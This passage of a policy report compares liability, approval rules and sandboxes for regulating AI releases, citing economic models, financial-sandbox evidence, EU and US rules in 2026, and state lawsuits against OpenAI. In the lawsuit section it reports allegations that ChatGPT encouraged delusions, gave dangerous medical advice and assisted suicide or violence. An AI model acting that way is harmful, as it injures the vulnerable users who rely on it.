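A developer that knows the truth and must pay for all harm releases only harmless products, and releases them to everyone at once. For such a developer, the required trial wastes most of a period. If a regulator can't tell whether a confident developer knows the truth or is just optimistic, full liability is better than the trial as long as there is more than a 30% chance that the developer knows. That threshold is not hard to meet for a familiar product, but few developers are likely to meet it for a new kind of capability, whose effects may emerge only in use.

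### Who looks for the harm

The rules also affect how hard a developer looks for possible harm, which partly determines how much it knows. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. Investigating more makes the firm less likely to finish the product. The regulator cares about consumers but not profits, and can investigate only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if somebody proves harm, and it may be able to ban a product without proof.

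The government can set the fines, the regulator's budget and the power to ban so that the regulator makes the right decisions, but the firm then spends nothing on investigating. If the expected harm is modest, the product stays on sale unless somebody proves it is dangerous, so anything the firm discovered could only hurt it. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless somebody shows that the harm is tolerable. The firm could show this, but it would gain nothing, because the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly would take all its profit.

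To make the firm investigate, the government has to accept worse decisions from the regulator, for example by limiting fines and allowing bans without proof. In one set of calculations, the product is worth 2 before subtracting harm, and half of that is profit. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigating, but the losses from getting it to do so would outweigh the benefits. When the expected harm is 1.65, getting the firm to investigate becomes worthwhile, and it spends 38%.

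Competition reduces each firm's effort to investigate harm. In another example, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on investigating. When two firms compete and the winner depends mostly on who spends more on development, neither spends anything on investigating. When luck matters more, each spends about 31% on it, and there is a 52% chance that at least one of them discovers how harmful the product is.

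These results apply best to products that are hard to change. An AI developer that finds a flaw can often retrain the model or add a filter, and the calculations omit this reason to look for flaws. The calculations also assume that a firm can't hide what it finds. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on quotas alone, since a cap on users doesn't make a firm look for harm. Leaving all the investigating to firms isn't a solution either. Figueroa and colleagues find it inefficient to keep a product off the market until its maker has proved it safe, because the regulator then never investigates.

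### Evidence from financial sandboxes

Regulators have run sandboxes since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced one for financial technology in 2015, and by 2023 there were about 100 around the world. The law professor Hilary Allen reviewed their first decade in *Regulatory Sandboxes* and found little evidence about whether they are good policy. The main studies measure how much money participating firms raised, how many patents they obtained and whether they survived. One study of the British sandbox found that participants raised 15% more capital, perhaps because investors treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval. The increase does not show whether customers were better off.

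Sandboxes also require a lot of resources. In a 2019 survey that Allen cites, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated how much they would need. The same report found that regulators could answer most of their questions without a live test. An attempt to run tests across several countries attracted 38 applications, and two of them reached live testing.

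Allen doubts that regulators learn as much from sandboxes as they hope. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators don't observe those that already comply with the rules or those that claim the rules don't apply to them. A regulator that has chosen a firm and helped it may also start to act as its "cheerleader". This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Guerreiro and colleagues add that high compliance costs could stifle innovation.

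This evidence counts less against the economic models than it seems to, because most real sandboxes relax existing rules for a few volunteers, whereas those in the models limit every risky product. Such compulsory limits have therefore hardly been tried in finance, and the closest precedent is the phased testing of new drugs. But the warnings about cost and capture apply at least as strongly to a compulsory scheme, which would need more staff and give companies more reason to influence it.

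A compulsory limit would also give companies a reason to get around it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends planning for such reactions from the start. For instance, an AI developer allowed to serve only a few outside customers could use the model more heavily itself.

### The law in December 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues describe Europe as closer to quantity regulation, with its bans and sandboxes, and the United States as relying more on liability. So far, Europe has planned this approach more than it has practiced it. The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have or share a sandbox by August 2, 2026. Days before that deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters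 into force*, member states now have until August 2, 2027, and the EU's AI Office may set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

The main obligations for high-risk systems will also come later. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products. Even when the sandboxes open, joining them will be voluntary. They may help a small company that is unsure how to comply, but they will not hold back an optimistic developer.

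The US government's voluntary review, which lets officials vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, has a similar weakness, because the developers with most to gain from skipping it are those that disagree with the government about the risks. But after the orders of June 2026, a company may doubt how voluntary the review is. A review also differs from a limited release, because officials can find flaws in a model but can't observe how millions of people will use it.

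A bill before Congress is closer to the approval rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which has not become law, would require approval before an advanced model is released. How well such a law worked would depend on whether the regulator could approve a limited release first. If the regulator could only approve or refuse a full release, it would have to refuse the capability in the table and would learn nothing from its use. A single decision makes more sense for published weights.

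Liability is already in use. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users.

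Much of the alleged harm is to users, so a charge that covered only harm to others would miss it. The states are suing over what OpenAI told the public, which may let them address harms that users did not expect. But the suits came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and the states still have to show that the chatbot contributed to each injury and that the user would not have suffered it anyway.

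Liability deters less when it is hard to prove. If the developer in the invented case has to pay for only half the harm, it will release at any probability of harm below 44% instead of 22%. A court could make up for this by doubling the damages, as long as the developer could pay. That would influence companies that take the risk seriously, but not those sure they will never be found responsible.
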